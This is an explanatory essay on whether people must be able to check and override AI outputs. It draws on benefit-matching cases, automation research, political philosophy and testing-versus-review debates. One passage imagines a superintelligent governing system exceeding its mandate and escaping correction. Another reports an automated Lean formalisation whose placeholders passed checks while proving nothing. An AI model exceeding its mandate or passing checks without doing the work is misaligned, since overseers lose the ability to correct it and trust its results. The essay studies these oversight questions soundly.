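# Human ability to check and override AI outputs as a condition of governance

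## Checking, directing and refusing a machine's output

Human oversight means that people monitor an automated system and can override it. Some AI laws now require it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) summarises the European Union's AI Act as requiring that high-risk systems be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, and that organisations using these systems assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. Such rules rest on the assumption that some people can tell when a machine's output is wrong and can do something about it. People disagree about whether a society can govern powerful AI systems without anyone who can do this, partly because "checking" covers several different abilities.

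A British case illustrates checking, directing and refusing a machine's output. In August 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, began a large search for parents who had moved abroad and were still drawing Child Benefit. The Home Office matched airline data against the list of claimants and gave HMRC the names of people who appeared to have left and stayed away. When HMRC opened an enquiry into a claimant, it immediately suspended the payment and wrote to ask for proof of residence. A match was in effect a machine's recommendation to stop a payment. The ​machine was far simpler than a language model, which makes it a useful example because its workings were easy to understand.

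### Four abilities

Faced with such a match, a benefits officer might be able to understand it, verify it, direct what the machine looks for next time, or refuse to act on it. (The four verbs come from Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, an essay on why the United States should keep its mathematicians.)

To understand the match, a person has to know why it came up. The airline data record intended travel, so a cancelled trip can look like a departure. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), the match also flagged people who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through Ireland and over the land border, because there was no record of a return flight.

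Verifying a match takes a separate source of evidence. HMRC had one in its payroll records, which show whether a claimant went on working in Britain during or after the supposed absence. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff checked these records first and dropped 12% of the matches before contacting anybody. For the full rollout, HMRC moved the check to the end of the process. The government told the UK Parliament (2025) that this was done to streamline the process. HMRC told the National Audit Office that a key reason was that temporary workers had replaced the experienced staff it had planned to use, and it judged the check too complicated for them.

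People direct a machine's output by setting the question it answers. The search covered twelve months of travel in the pilot and five years in the rollout. In March 2026 HMRC excluded Northern Ireland claimants travelling to Ireland from the search and added sea and rail crossings. The people who make these choices affect thousands of cases without reviewing them individually.

The power to refuse a machine's output is of little use without some way of telling correct outputs from incorrect ones. Here, refusing a match would have meant continuing the payment. HMRC's first rollout began with 23,794 enquiries, and the National Audit Office estimated that 38% of the matches HMRC investigated were ineligible claimants. Another 59% were people whom HMRC confirmed as eligible or dropped because of the payroll check. An officer who accepted every match would therefore have cut off a majority who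 were probably entitled to the money, while one who refused every match would have kept paying the 38% who were ineligible.

Any of the four abilities can exist alone. An officer from Belfast might see at a glance why a neighbour's name had come up, but have no access to payroll records, have no say over the search and be under instruction to suspend. A clerk with the payroll records could establish that a claimant had worked in Leeds all year without knowing how the match arose. An official can widen a search from one year to five without ever learning what the extra four years bring in. Operators can also refuse automatic control without diagnosing a fault. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) mentions an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

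Officials can also have a legal power to refuse a machine's output that has no effect in practice. Until April 2022, Australian law required officials to reduce or cancel the income support of job seekers who persistently missed their obligations without a reasonable excuse. An amendment then let officials decide against doing so after considering the person's circumstances. Nobody changed the computer system to match, so it kept cancelling payments automatically. *Shadows of robodebt as welfare unlawfully cancelled*, by Wong and Mitchell, reports that this affected 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that the cancellations were unlawful and that neither agency's quality assurance had caught them. After the head of the department ordered a pause, another 45 people lost their payments automatically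 under a neighbouring provision of the same act.

### The terms

From here on, verification means establishing that an output meets a stated standard, using a test that does not rely on the producer's word. Validation means establishing that the standard is the one people wanted. The child benefit match could pass verification, since the data did contain an outward flight and no return. It could still fail validation, because the lack of a recorded return flight is poor evidence that someone no longer lives in the country.

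Review is weaker than either. It means reading an output for plausibility, with or without verification, and much of what organisations call checking is review. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which examines people working with AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence), points out that a user may keep prompting, reviewing and approving while paying only superficial attention to the details that need judgement. To an observer, that user looks like a diligent overseer. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong, widens the gap between how careful the oversight looks and how careful it is.

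A person overrides a machine's output by changing it, stopping it or refusing it, where "refusing" means declining to act on it. The override rate is the share of outputs that human reviewers change or reject. This rate is hard to interpret on its own, because a low rate may mean either that the machine's outputs are good or that the reviewers are not checking them carefully.

Organisations can lose control of systems they understand well. Opacity, where people cannot learn why a system produced an output, matters a great deal for modern AI, but it was not the main problem in either benefits case. HMRC knew the weaknesses of the airline data before it began, and the Australian rule was written in an act of parliament.

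In some fields, verification can go as far as mathematical proof. A specification states precisely what an output or system must satisfy, and formal verification uses a computer-checked proof to show that an object satisfies its specification. For example, an engineer might prove that a program never writes outside the memory set aside for it. Unlike a test, which covers only the inputs someone tried, the proof covers every possible input.

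A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that checks each step of a proof written in a formal language. It accepts only steps that the rules of its logic allow, so the reader need not trust the author, whether person or machine. Mathematicians mostly write in ordinary prose and symbols, so somebody must first translate their work into the formal language, which is called formalisation. Formalising and checking a proof does not settle validation because, as Park notes, a flawless proof may answer a badly specified question.

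### Three levels of checking

People can check a single output, a deployed system, or a developer's claims about its system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three similar layers. In the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. In the systemic layer, a designer monitors results across many patients and retrains the model when performance declines. In the compliance layer, officers enforce regulations and contracts, which overlaps only in part with testing a developer's claims.

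People can check different things depending on whether they see individual cases or totals. An HMRC officer who discovers that one claimant never left the country cannot know whether such mistakes make up a twentieth of the caseload or more than half of it. The auditors could know this because they had the totals, but no officer could have used those totals to decide what to do about the next name on the list.

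Outsiders can test some of developers' claims much more fully than others. When OpenAI announced in May 2026 that one of its models had disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős, nine mathematicians published their own verification the same day, as Park recounts. They could do so because a proof contains its own evidence. A claim that a model is safe to release is harder to check, because much of the evidence lies in models, data and experiments to which outsiders have limited access.

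### What "condition" could mean

Calling human checking a condition of governance may mean that no society can govern AI without it, or that governance goes better with it. One clear example of a powerful system that people govern well though nobody can check its outputs would refute the first claim but not the second. To refute the second, a critic would have to show that human checkers add nothing, or that they do harm by making a bad system look respectable.

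The ability to check and override AI outputs could be required of every user, some community of experts, or institutions such as courts, regulators and auditors. Requiring every user to verify what AI produces looks as hopeless as expecting every patient to be able to read a drug trial. Hardly anyone would deny that it is useful for some institution to be able to check. People disagree more about whether a society needs a body of people who understand the outputs themselves, or whether its institutions can manage with test results and the power to punish.

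Gaube and colleagues lean towards the institutional reading. They define oversight as deliberate work, often distributed across people and organisations, and judge it by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. An operator may watch single outputs while a domain expert takes the borderline cases and the developers look at the long run, but these roles have to connect. They argue that an overseer can intervene only with enough understanding to recognise that something is wrong and enough control to act on it, and that giving people responsibility without that control creates only an illusion of control. The Australian officials had this kind of illusory discretion for two years.

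### Wiener, Samuel and Bainbridge

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, raised this worry in *Science* in May 1960. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) warns that a machine that works much faster than its makers can finish its task long before they understand what it is doing, and by then their criticism is of no use. Wiener saw this risk even though he granted that people may, in principle, eventually be able to understand any machine they build.

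Wiener compared the overseer's position to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which the patient's muscles are sound but he cannot stand because he no longer senses where his limbs are. An off switch is similarly useless to people who lack the information to know when to press it. Wiener also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire. In present terms, he was calling for systems to be validated in advance where override will come too late.

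Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers-playing program, replied in the same journal that September. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that it has no will, that it puts out only what people have put into it, except for rare malfunctions, and that its apparent intentions are those of its programmer. Two decades later, in comments drafted for a colleague, Samuel (1981) still considered Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and accused Wiener's followers of blaming the computer for human failings.

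Samuel was probably right that the machine has no will, but Wiener's argument, including his bottle factory example, does not depend on its having one. Wiener had also answered the "nothing comes out" point before Samuel made it, with the example of checkers programs that learned to beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction. Even if every rule in such a program may trace back to its author, the author may still be unable to predict its next move. Samuel's reply holds up better as a point about responsibility, because if the intentions are the programmer's, somebody can be held to account.

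Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about the problem in industrial plants and flight decks. She observed that designers automate because they regard the human operator as unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator must also watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skills that fade without use, and the operator needs more skill than usual because something has gone wrong. It also requires a feel for the current state of the process, which is why manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. Watching is no easier, since even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens.

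Bainbridge argued that an operator cannot check in real time whether a plant's computer is following its rules, because the computer was installed to decide faster than the operator and weigh more factors. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear what standard the operator should use to judge them. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not supply one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she held that nobody should build the plant, which is also a form of refusal, but one made years earlier and by different people.

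*Ironies of Automation* is a short paper that draws on other people's studies and reports no new experiment, yet writers on AI still start from it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies it to today's agents. Its argument doesn't extend to every use of AI, though. Checking a machine is impossible when the operator must keep pace with it and can compare its output only with their own, weaker judgement of the same question. A benefits decision can wait a week, and an official can check it against a payroll record, which is a different kind of evidence. Much of the disagreement over AI is about how many of its uses resemble a control room, where the operator has neither the time nor the separate evidence, and how many resemble a benefits office.

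Park and others hold that people cannot govern a system that none of them understands. An opposing view is that testing before release and liability for harm afterwards can replace human review of outputs. A third view is that machines can do most of the checking while people set the standard. This approach draws on scalable oversight, a set of methods that use AI to help people judge work they could not judge unaided.

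## The case that people must understand what machines produce

"A proof is a product. Understanding is a capacity," Park writes, and he bases most of his argument on this difference. Machines may produce more and more proofs, but only people who have spent years learning how can interpret, test, extend and challenge them. Park compares this to surgery. Even if someone had filmed every operation ever performed, nobody would attempt open-heart surgery after only watching the films. Human experts had to discuss, simplify and improve even the machine's disproof of Erdős's conjecture before other mathematicians could build on it.

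Park is a mathematician at the University of Sydney, and part of his purpose is to win money for his own field. His argument deserves a hearing apart from that purpose. It runs roughly as follows, though he leaves the third step implicit:

1. Every sophisticated system eventually fails in a way its designers did not foresee.
2. Tracing such a failure to its cause takes people who understand the system from the inside.
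3. To govern a system is, among other things, to be able to correct it when it fails.
4. So nobody can govern a system that nobody understands.

### Testing the steps

The claim about unforeseen failure is hard to dispute because "eventually" sets no time limit. Formal verification can rule out only the failures that somebody thought to include in the specification. But the claim doesn't establish how much harm the failures would do. An organisation can tolerate failures that are minor, visible and reversible, and patch the system by trial and error. Park's argument depends on failures that are serious or slow to surface, and his examples (military logistics, financial risk, critical infrastructure) are mostly of that kind.

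The claim that correcting a system requires understanding how it works inside is weaker. Operators often deal with a fault without knowing its cause, by going back to an earlier version or switching the system off. AI developers already work somewhat like this. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, describes them as adding chips and data and adjusting settings until the results improve, without knowing why. The natural reply is that after such a repair, nobody can tell whether the fault is gone or has only stopped showing.

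Park's best evidence for inside understanding is a small neural network that researchers trained on modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of clock faces, where nine plus five makes two. When they examined how the network worked, they found that it had developed its own method, using Fourier transforms (which break a signal into waves) to turn addition into rotation around a circle. They could recognize the method only because they already knew Fourier analysis. But Park says that frontier systems are many orders of magnitude larger than this toy network and that no systematic theory explains how large networks form concepts.

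That admission is a problem for his conclusion. If nobody can govern a system that nobody understands, and nobody understands today's largest models, then nobody governs them now, and hiring a thousand more mathematicians would not change that for years. Park could accept this, or he could say that control comes in degrees and grows with understanding. The second position is easier to believe, but it makes human understanding valuable rather than indispensable.

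The essay also changes what it asks people to understand. Park compares mathematicians to the engineers in an automated water plant, who understand water chemistry, the thing the machine acts on. The mathematicians who verified the Erdős disproof understood the proof and did not need to understand the model that wrote it. In both cases people can judge the machine's work while knowing little about how it works inside. This helps Park's broader position, because outputs are easier to understand than frontier models. It helps much less with an output such as a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, which has no chain of reasoning for an expert to follow.

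Correcting a system can mean stopping it. A society that can withdraw a system still governs it to some extent, even if nobody can repair it. Park worries that a model may be right so often that people come to depend on it, and the losses from withdrawing it would then be more than anyone will accept. The power to stop a system therefore depends on keeping another way to do its work.

### From some people to every output

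Park's argument that some people must understand what machines produce supports having a standing body of people who can investigate when something looks wrong. It does not show that people must check each output. The chemist at the water plant, for example, does not test every glass. To require checking each output, Park would need two further premises, that people can catch a failure only by reading each output and that a single missed failure does harm nobody can undo. Both may be true of an order to fire a missile, but neither is true of most of what machines produce, and Park does not claim otherwise.

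Sampling can handle much of the routine checking. A random sample of HMRC's child benefit enquiries would have exposed the poor matching, but it would not have helped claimants outside the sample, whose payments had already stopped. Their complaint is about how an authority treated them, and a low overall error rate would not resolve it.

### If the machine never errs

Park's argument from failure does not apply to a machine that makes no mistakes, but several arguments from political philosophy still do. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) applies two of them, from John Rawls and Philip Pettit, to AI. Rawls held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse, which requires officials to justify their power with reasons that citizens can assess. If citizens cannot follow a machine's reasons,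 they cannot tell whether they would accept them, even if its decisions turn out well.

Pettit defines freedom as not being subject to anyone's power to interfere arbitrarily in one's life, even if that power is never used. A servant with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind at any time and the servant could do nothing about it. On this view, even a perfectly benevolent machine dominates the people it governs unless they can effectively contest what it does.

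Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, grants that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this entitles them to rule. He calls that inference the "expert/boss fallacy": "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent rather than from expertise, and most people have never consented to their government. Estlund argues that a justification for authority must be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view, which exclude the crazy and the vicious but include many people who are simply wrong. Under this test, a state may not use Catholic doctrine to justify coercing atheists, even if the pope has direct knowledge of God's will.

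Accuracy still matters in Estlund's theory. A jury's verdict binds people, within limits, even when it is mistaken, partly because trials tend to reach the right answer. A coin flip would be just as fair, but people would have far less obligation to obey it.

The economist Bryan Caplan replied to Estlund in Cato Unbound with *The Circularity of General Acceptability* (2006). He argued that "because I know best", when true, is a better answer than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's test comes close to a circular defence of democracy. Caplan has a point, because a great deal depends on which views count as qualified, and Estlund's opening statement leaves that list unfinished. A machine whose reasoning nobody understood might also pass the test if every qualified point of view accepted its record as a good reason to follow it, so the argument that people must understand the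 machine needs another premise.

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher (2016) argues that legitimate procedures must allow people to take part in them and comprehend them. He uses "algocracy" to mean a system of governance in which algorithms structure and constrain what people can do. He argues that growing reliance on algorithms limits both participation and comprehension, and so threatens legitimacy. He gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to any shelf with space, so unrelated products sit side by side. The workers know what the system is for, but they cannot find anything without its directions.

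Danaher thinks that knowing a system's purpose is not enough when a state uses it to coerce people. If an algorithm selects someone for a tax audit, that person should be able to scrutinise the factors behind the selection, though not in extremely fine detail. He does not say how much detail is required between those two levels. Requiring little more than the purpose would permit most of what governments now do with algorithms, while requiring close to extremely fine detail would forbid nearly all machine learning.

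Danaher does not conclude that governments should give up algorithms, because outcomes also contribute to legitimacy in his account, and algorithms can find tax evaders whom an understaffed agency would miss. But he doubts that human review is a remedy. If no human can interpret a system, reviewers cannot check it. If only experts can interpret it, citizens and courts have to take their word, and the experts rule instead of the algorithm. His best hope is a legal right to review combined with technology that enhances ordinary people's minds, but he is pessimistic about the technology arriving in time.

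This poses a problem for Park, because a country could fund its mathematicians generously and satisfy the demand that some people understand, yet leave everyone else as dependent as before. Park's experts would make the machines easier to correct, but they would not make rule by machines any more legitimate by Danaher's standard.

### What the powerful must be able to explain

Lazar argues for a more practicable standard, that reasonably competent citizens must be able to determine whether those who govern them have the right to do so and follow proper procedures. He imagines a town whose computer secretly picks 100 residents as litter constables and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up some rubbish. Because nobody can confirm the constable's status, the order gives you no reason to obey, even though the computer did select that person.

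Someone who bases every decision on a horoscope and prospers by luck is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. Lazar thinks the same is true of a community that follows a machine it cannot understand.

Lazar's practical demands are fairly modest. The powerful owe explanations mainly to the political community, and only partly to the person a decision affects. They must be able to explain a decision when asked, but need not explain every one. They can often explain a whole decision system at once and, where secrecy matters, do so before elected representatives. The explanation should show, among other things, which rules the system applied and on what evidence, whether it treated like cases alike, whether a small change in the data would have reversed the result, and who authorised the system's use. Lazar says none of this requires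 a technical account of how an inscrutable model works.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent thousands of debt notices to welfare recipients, is one of his cases. Explaining its income-averaging rule was enough to show that the government had no right to apply it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) similarly treats opacity as a defect of legitimacy but denies that people must be able to dissect every output. The political argument, like Park's, therefore does not require case-by-case checking, but it also requires, as his does not, that ordinary citizens and not only specialists be able to judge how they are governed.

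Lazar also considers the objection that people would rather have a mysterious treatment that works than a well-understood one that works less well. He replies that medicine has controlled trials, doctors whom patients have reason to trust, and interests that broadly align, and that government by algorithm often lacks all of these. When a judge detains a defendant because software predicts a new arrest, nobody finds out what the defendant would have done if released. The reply is convincing for cases like that, but it does little to answer the objection where officials can measure results.

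### Rost's six conditions

Rost, who runs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, asks what would happen if a governing system far exceeded the people it governs in cognitive ability. He argues that theories of government have always assumed "cognitive comparability", meaning that rulers and ruled have roughly similar cognitive abilities. To test this, he imagines a superintelligent system with a limited mandate, a human override and regular votes on whether to keep it, and he assumes that it at least tries to do its job. He then applies six conditions, treating each as necessary.

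| Condition | What it asks | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Fails; needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Can overseers see its reasoning, demand answers and impose sanctions? | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | Can people contest and control what it does? | Fails; needs new political theory |
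| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | Fails; better institutions might help |
| Resilience | Can the rest of government carry on if it breaks? | Fails; better institutions might help |

The failure of subsidiarity is the least obvious of the four. Legislatures that see the system doing well would give it more tasks, each time by a democratic vote. In a crisis, the system would exceed its mandate, and because it succeeded, it would probably win approval afterwards. Resilience fails because one system that does so much is a single point of failure. Rost thinks having several systems check one another might solve this.

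Rost also argues that three of the conditions, legitimacy, accountability and non-domination, fail together. In existing institutions they act as separate checks. A central bank may be vague about its reasoning and still have to answer to a legislative committee, and politicians can still replace its leaders. But all three checks depend on the overseers' ability to judge the institution's work. Overseers who lose that ability can no longer follow the reasons, evaluate the answers or tell when to object. This part of the argument applies even without superintelligence. If a small regulator's only two modellers resigned, it would lose most of its checks at once, even though it kept all its legal powers.

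The conclusion about legitimacy is less secure. Rost distinguishes reasoning that people cannot follow because they lack the tools, which he concedes is an engineering problem, from reasoning that no human could follow with any tools. He expects the second kind, because a system whose advantage comes from thinking in ways people cannot would lose that advantage if it had to reason in human terms. But a machine may be better than people at finding answers without being better at understanding them. Mathematicians failed to find the Erdős disproof for eighty years, yet they could follow it once they saw it. One result in geometry proves little about economic policy, but it does show that people can follow an answer even when a machine is far better at finding it.

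Critics may also say that Rost built his result into his premises by applying tests from democratic theory to a system he defined as beyond its overseers' comprehension. He answers that the same tests give varied results for existing institutions, with central banks largely passing on accountability, for example, and emergency powers straining corrigibility. This shows that the tests are not rigged in general, but not that his imagined system could ever have passed the ones that require comprehension.

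### Central banks and courts

Citizens already obey institutions whose work they cannot check. Few people could evaluate an interest rate decision or a constitutional judgment, but most do not think this makes central banks and courts illegitimate. Estlund allowed for such cases in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), writing that the question "What makes you boss?" can sometimes have a satisfactory answer.

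The usual answer is that other people can check. Economists outside the central bank dispute its forecasts. Legislators, with economists on their staff, can compare inflation with the target and question the bank's leaders. Rost notes that legislators also occasionally change the bank's mandate. Judges publish reasons that a diligent reader can follow, so other lawyers can attack the reasoning and higher courts can reverse it. Danaher accepts that deference to experts is part of public life but regards it as a compromise that people should reduce if they can. He worries that data-mining widens the gap between experts and everyone else.

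It is less clear who the rival experts on AI would be. An outside economist can see the same prices as the central bank, but outsiders see little of the evidence behind an AI developer's claims. Revocation is also difficult, because a legislature may still have the legal power to withdraw a system long after everyone who could do the work without it has left.

The comparison with central banks also supports the case for human understanding less than its defenders might like. Much of the check on a central bank comes from the inflation figure, which a legislator can compare with the target without any opinion about the bank's models. Someone independent has to be able to judge the bank's performance, but that doesn't mean they have to understand how the bank achieved it.

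### Park's proposals

Park wants the United States government to treat mathematical capacity as a strategic asset on a par with semiconductors, and he makes four proposals. One is to protect the whole route by which people become research mathematicians, from undergraduate programmes to permanent jobs. Another is to stop demanding immediate applications from every project, since the Erdős disproof relied on number theory developed over a century. There is a partial precedent. After a National Research Council committee warned in 1984 that support for mathematics had eroded, funding rose substantially, but it never reached the committee's targets and the commitment faded within a decade.

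These two proposals would certainly preserve mathematicians, but it is less clear whether they would preserve oversight of AI, because Park doesn't estimate how many people oversight needs. He argues that training in pure mathematics teaches the habits an auditor needs, such as finding the assumption an argument depends on. This is plausible, but apart from the modular arithmetic network, he offers little evidence of mathematicians auditing models.

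His proposal for public institutions that evaluate frontier systems, with their own access to models, data and experiments, is stronger. It would create the rival experts that the comparison with central banks presupposes, whatever one thinks about pure mathematics.

Park's remaining proposal is the most concrete. The law would require an AI system that does consequential reasoning to state the claims the decision depends on in a formal, machine-checkable form, with a proof or certificate attached. Auditors could then check those claims with independent tools, but people would still have to know what the formal statements mean. Park reports that one automated attempt to formalise the Erdős disproof in Lean filled the gaps with placeholders that passed the program's checks but proved nothing.

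Park concedes that a valid proof can rest on false premises, and in many practical decisions the problem is in the premises. A model that plans military supply routes might prove that its route is the shortest on its map. That proof would still be valid if the map showed a bridge that no longer existed, but the convoy would be unable to cross.

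## The case for testing and liability instead of human review

A trial run would have found the missing bridge without anyone reading the proof. People who favour testing and liability over human review generalise from cases like this one. They would govern an AI system by measuring how often it goes wrong and making whoever built or deployed it pay for any harm it causes. This would not require anyone to read each output, or perhaps even to understand how the system works.

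Official policy mostly favors human review. According to *The right to human decision*, the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States are among those that have endorsed a right to have a person with final authority review important automated decisions. Critics argue that reviewers protect hardly anyone, or that they are unnecessary when a system has a good enough record.

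### Green's survey

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) is the best-known critique of human review. It covers 41 documents on government algorithms, including laws, bills, official guidance and court rulings. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human input.

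Agencies can easily get round a ban on "solely" automated decisions, such as the one in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, by employing someone to click "approve". Rules that preserve officials' discretion depend on them overriding the right outputs, and Green concludes from experiments and field studies that they usually don't. Policies that require "meaningful" human review tend to require that reviewers be able to overrule the machine, understand it and weigh other information, but none provides a way to tell whether a particular arrangement qualifies.

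Green's second complaint is that human review makes a bad system look safe. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, provided that the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. Green argues that if the Supreme Court did not trust COMPAS to do that, it should have barred judges from consulting it.

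Green would instead require an agency to justify a system in writing before using it. He would ban some uses outright, including police facial recognition. For the rest, the agency would assess how much discretion the decision needs and how well the algorithm has done in rigorous, open tests. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm could decide mostly or entirely by itself, and Green warns that too much human involvement might make the results worse. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is poor, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people would decide by default, and the agency could add the algorithm only if experiments showed that it improved their decisions.

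The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. His proposal therefore moves human judgement from individual outputs to the decision to adopt the system.

### What the reviewer is for

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) criticize lawmakers for adding a person to automated decisions without saying what that person is there to do. They take no side on whether machines should decide. They list nine possible roles for the person: correcting errors, taking over when the system breaks down, giving reasons, respecting the dignity of the people affected, being accountable, slowing the process down, keeping a person employed, helping users deal with the system, and showing that somebody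 has done something.

These roles require different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who explains a decision must understand it but doesn't need the power to change it, and someone who is there to take the blame only needs to be present. Testing can replace only some of these roles. A good test record can make error correction unnecessary, but a prisoner cannot learn from it why his sentence is longer than his cellmate's.

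Some evidence favors human review even for error correction. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that accused claimants of fraud and began taking their wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93% of these accusations wrong, compared with 44% of those in which a human reviewer took part. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that even poor review can remove many errors from a very bad system. Still, a test on a few dozen old cases should have stopped Michigan from launching either version.

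The role of taking the blame has attracted the most criticism. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that is built to crumple in a crash. Unlike the car part, which protects the driver, a "moral crumple zone" protects the technology and the people behind it at the expense of the nearest human.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open, and operators shut off emergency pumps that were cooling the reactor. The control room had no direct gauge of the cooling water in a critical tank, so the operators had to infer the level from a different tank that stayed full. Managers had also tolerated clogged filters for weeks. Early headlines blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects to stopping the inquiry there, because designers, managers and regulators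 had shaped what the operators could know.

She applies the idea to the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was partly to blame, since police found she had been streaming a television programme. But Uber had given her the kind of monitoring job that Bainbridge thought nobody could do attentively for long.

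The same pattern appeared in Detroit, where police arrested an innocent man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said the technology had not failed, although according to Green he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A nominal reviewer can thus weaken liability as well as fail to catch errors, because the blame falls on the reviewer rather than on the people who chose the system.

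### Trusting a record

Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane worked out its main mechanism in 1971, and they still prescribe lithium without fully understanding why it steadies mood. The philosopher Alex John London uses these drugs in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) to argue that medicine should not demand explanations from an AI system whose accuracy it can measure. He adds that hospitals should use such a system only for the specific tasks on which somebody has tested it. Lazar replied to the medical comparison that government algorithms often lack anything like a controlled trial. London could agree and say that governments should run the trials.

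Critics of opaque machines may also hold them to a higher standard than people. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli and colleagues argue that human decision-makers are much less transparent than these critics assume. A judge can give reasons for a sentence without knowing everything that influenced it, and people accept those reasons. If such reasons are enough from judges, they should be enough from machines. This is a good argument against demanding a full technical account of a model, but judges and machines still differ. Lawyers can question a judge's reasoning on appeal, and one judge's prejudice affects only that judge's cases, while a single fault in MIDAS affected claimants across Michigan.

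In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argues that an authority is normally justified if people would act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by judging for themselves. For example, a driver who wants to avoid a flooded road does better to follow the diversion signs than to guess. On this account, a machine could have authority because of its track record, which is close to what Estlund called the expert/boss fallacy. But Raz excludes matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, such as whom to marry. In later work he also says that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about who has authority, so an excellent record is of little use if nobody can verify it.

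Lobel (2024) takes the argument furthest in *Automation Rights*, proposing that the law recognise a right to demand automation, and sometimes a duty to use it, where machines outperform people. In some cases the law would forbid human intervention. She thinks regulators should judge machines against the people they would replace, not against perfection, and compare the two on accuracy, scale, opacity, traceability of failures, capacity to improve, and liability. Lobel sees the fact that a human override can make decisions worse as a reason to remove the human. Green agrees that overrides can do this, but takes it as a reason to hesitate before adopting the machine.

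She asks for the right comparison, but her own examples don't always provide it. She cites a figure from the US road safety agency that 94% of serious crashes are due to human error. The agency was recording the last failure in the chain of events before each crash, and it warned against reading this as the cause. The figure also cannot show how many crashes a self-driving lorry would have in the same conditions. Her aviation example is better. Aircraft may fly with only a thousand feet of vertical separation if, among other things, the autopilot holds the altitude. But the pilots stay in their seats and can take over. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) classes this as a human "on the loop", who supervises and steps in when needed.

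Full automation also predates the debate about AI. *Taming the Digital Leviathan* notes that Norway was already using fully automated decisions to calculate benefits in 1972. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) accepts automation for something like a fishing licence, as long as the applicant can soon appeal to a person, but argues that officials need a rationale for most administrative actions at the time they take them. Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023), in *How AI can learn from the law*, propose bringing in humans only on appeal, which would save a great deal of reviewing. Green objects that relying on later review leaves it to people already harmed by a decision to complain, and many of them lack the knowledge or means to do so.

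The pocket calculator is an everyday model of a tool that people trust without re-checking its answers. They can do this because arithmetic has agreed right answers, anyone can test a sum by another method, and millions of users would notice a common error. Users are less likely to notice a rare one. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely's calculations with prime numbers failed to agree, and he found that Intel's Pentium chip got certain divisions wrong. Intel estimated that the fault affected about one in nine billion random divisions.

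### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose that a system fails with probability p each time it runs, and that the runs are independent. The chance that it gets through n runs without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p needs enough runs that a system failing at rate p would have at most a 5% chance of passing by luck:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p). The numerator is almost exactly −3 and, when p is small, the denominator is almost exactly −p, so the tester needs about 3/p runs without a failure.

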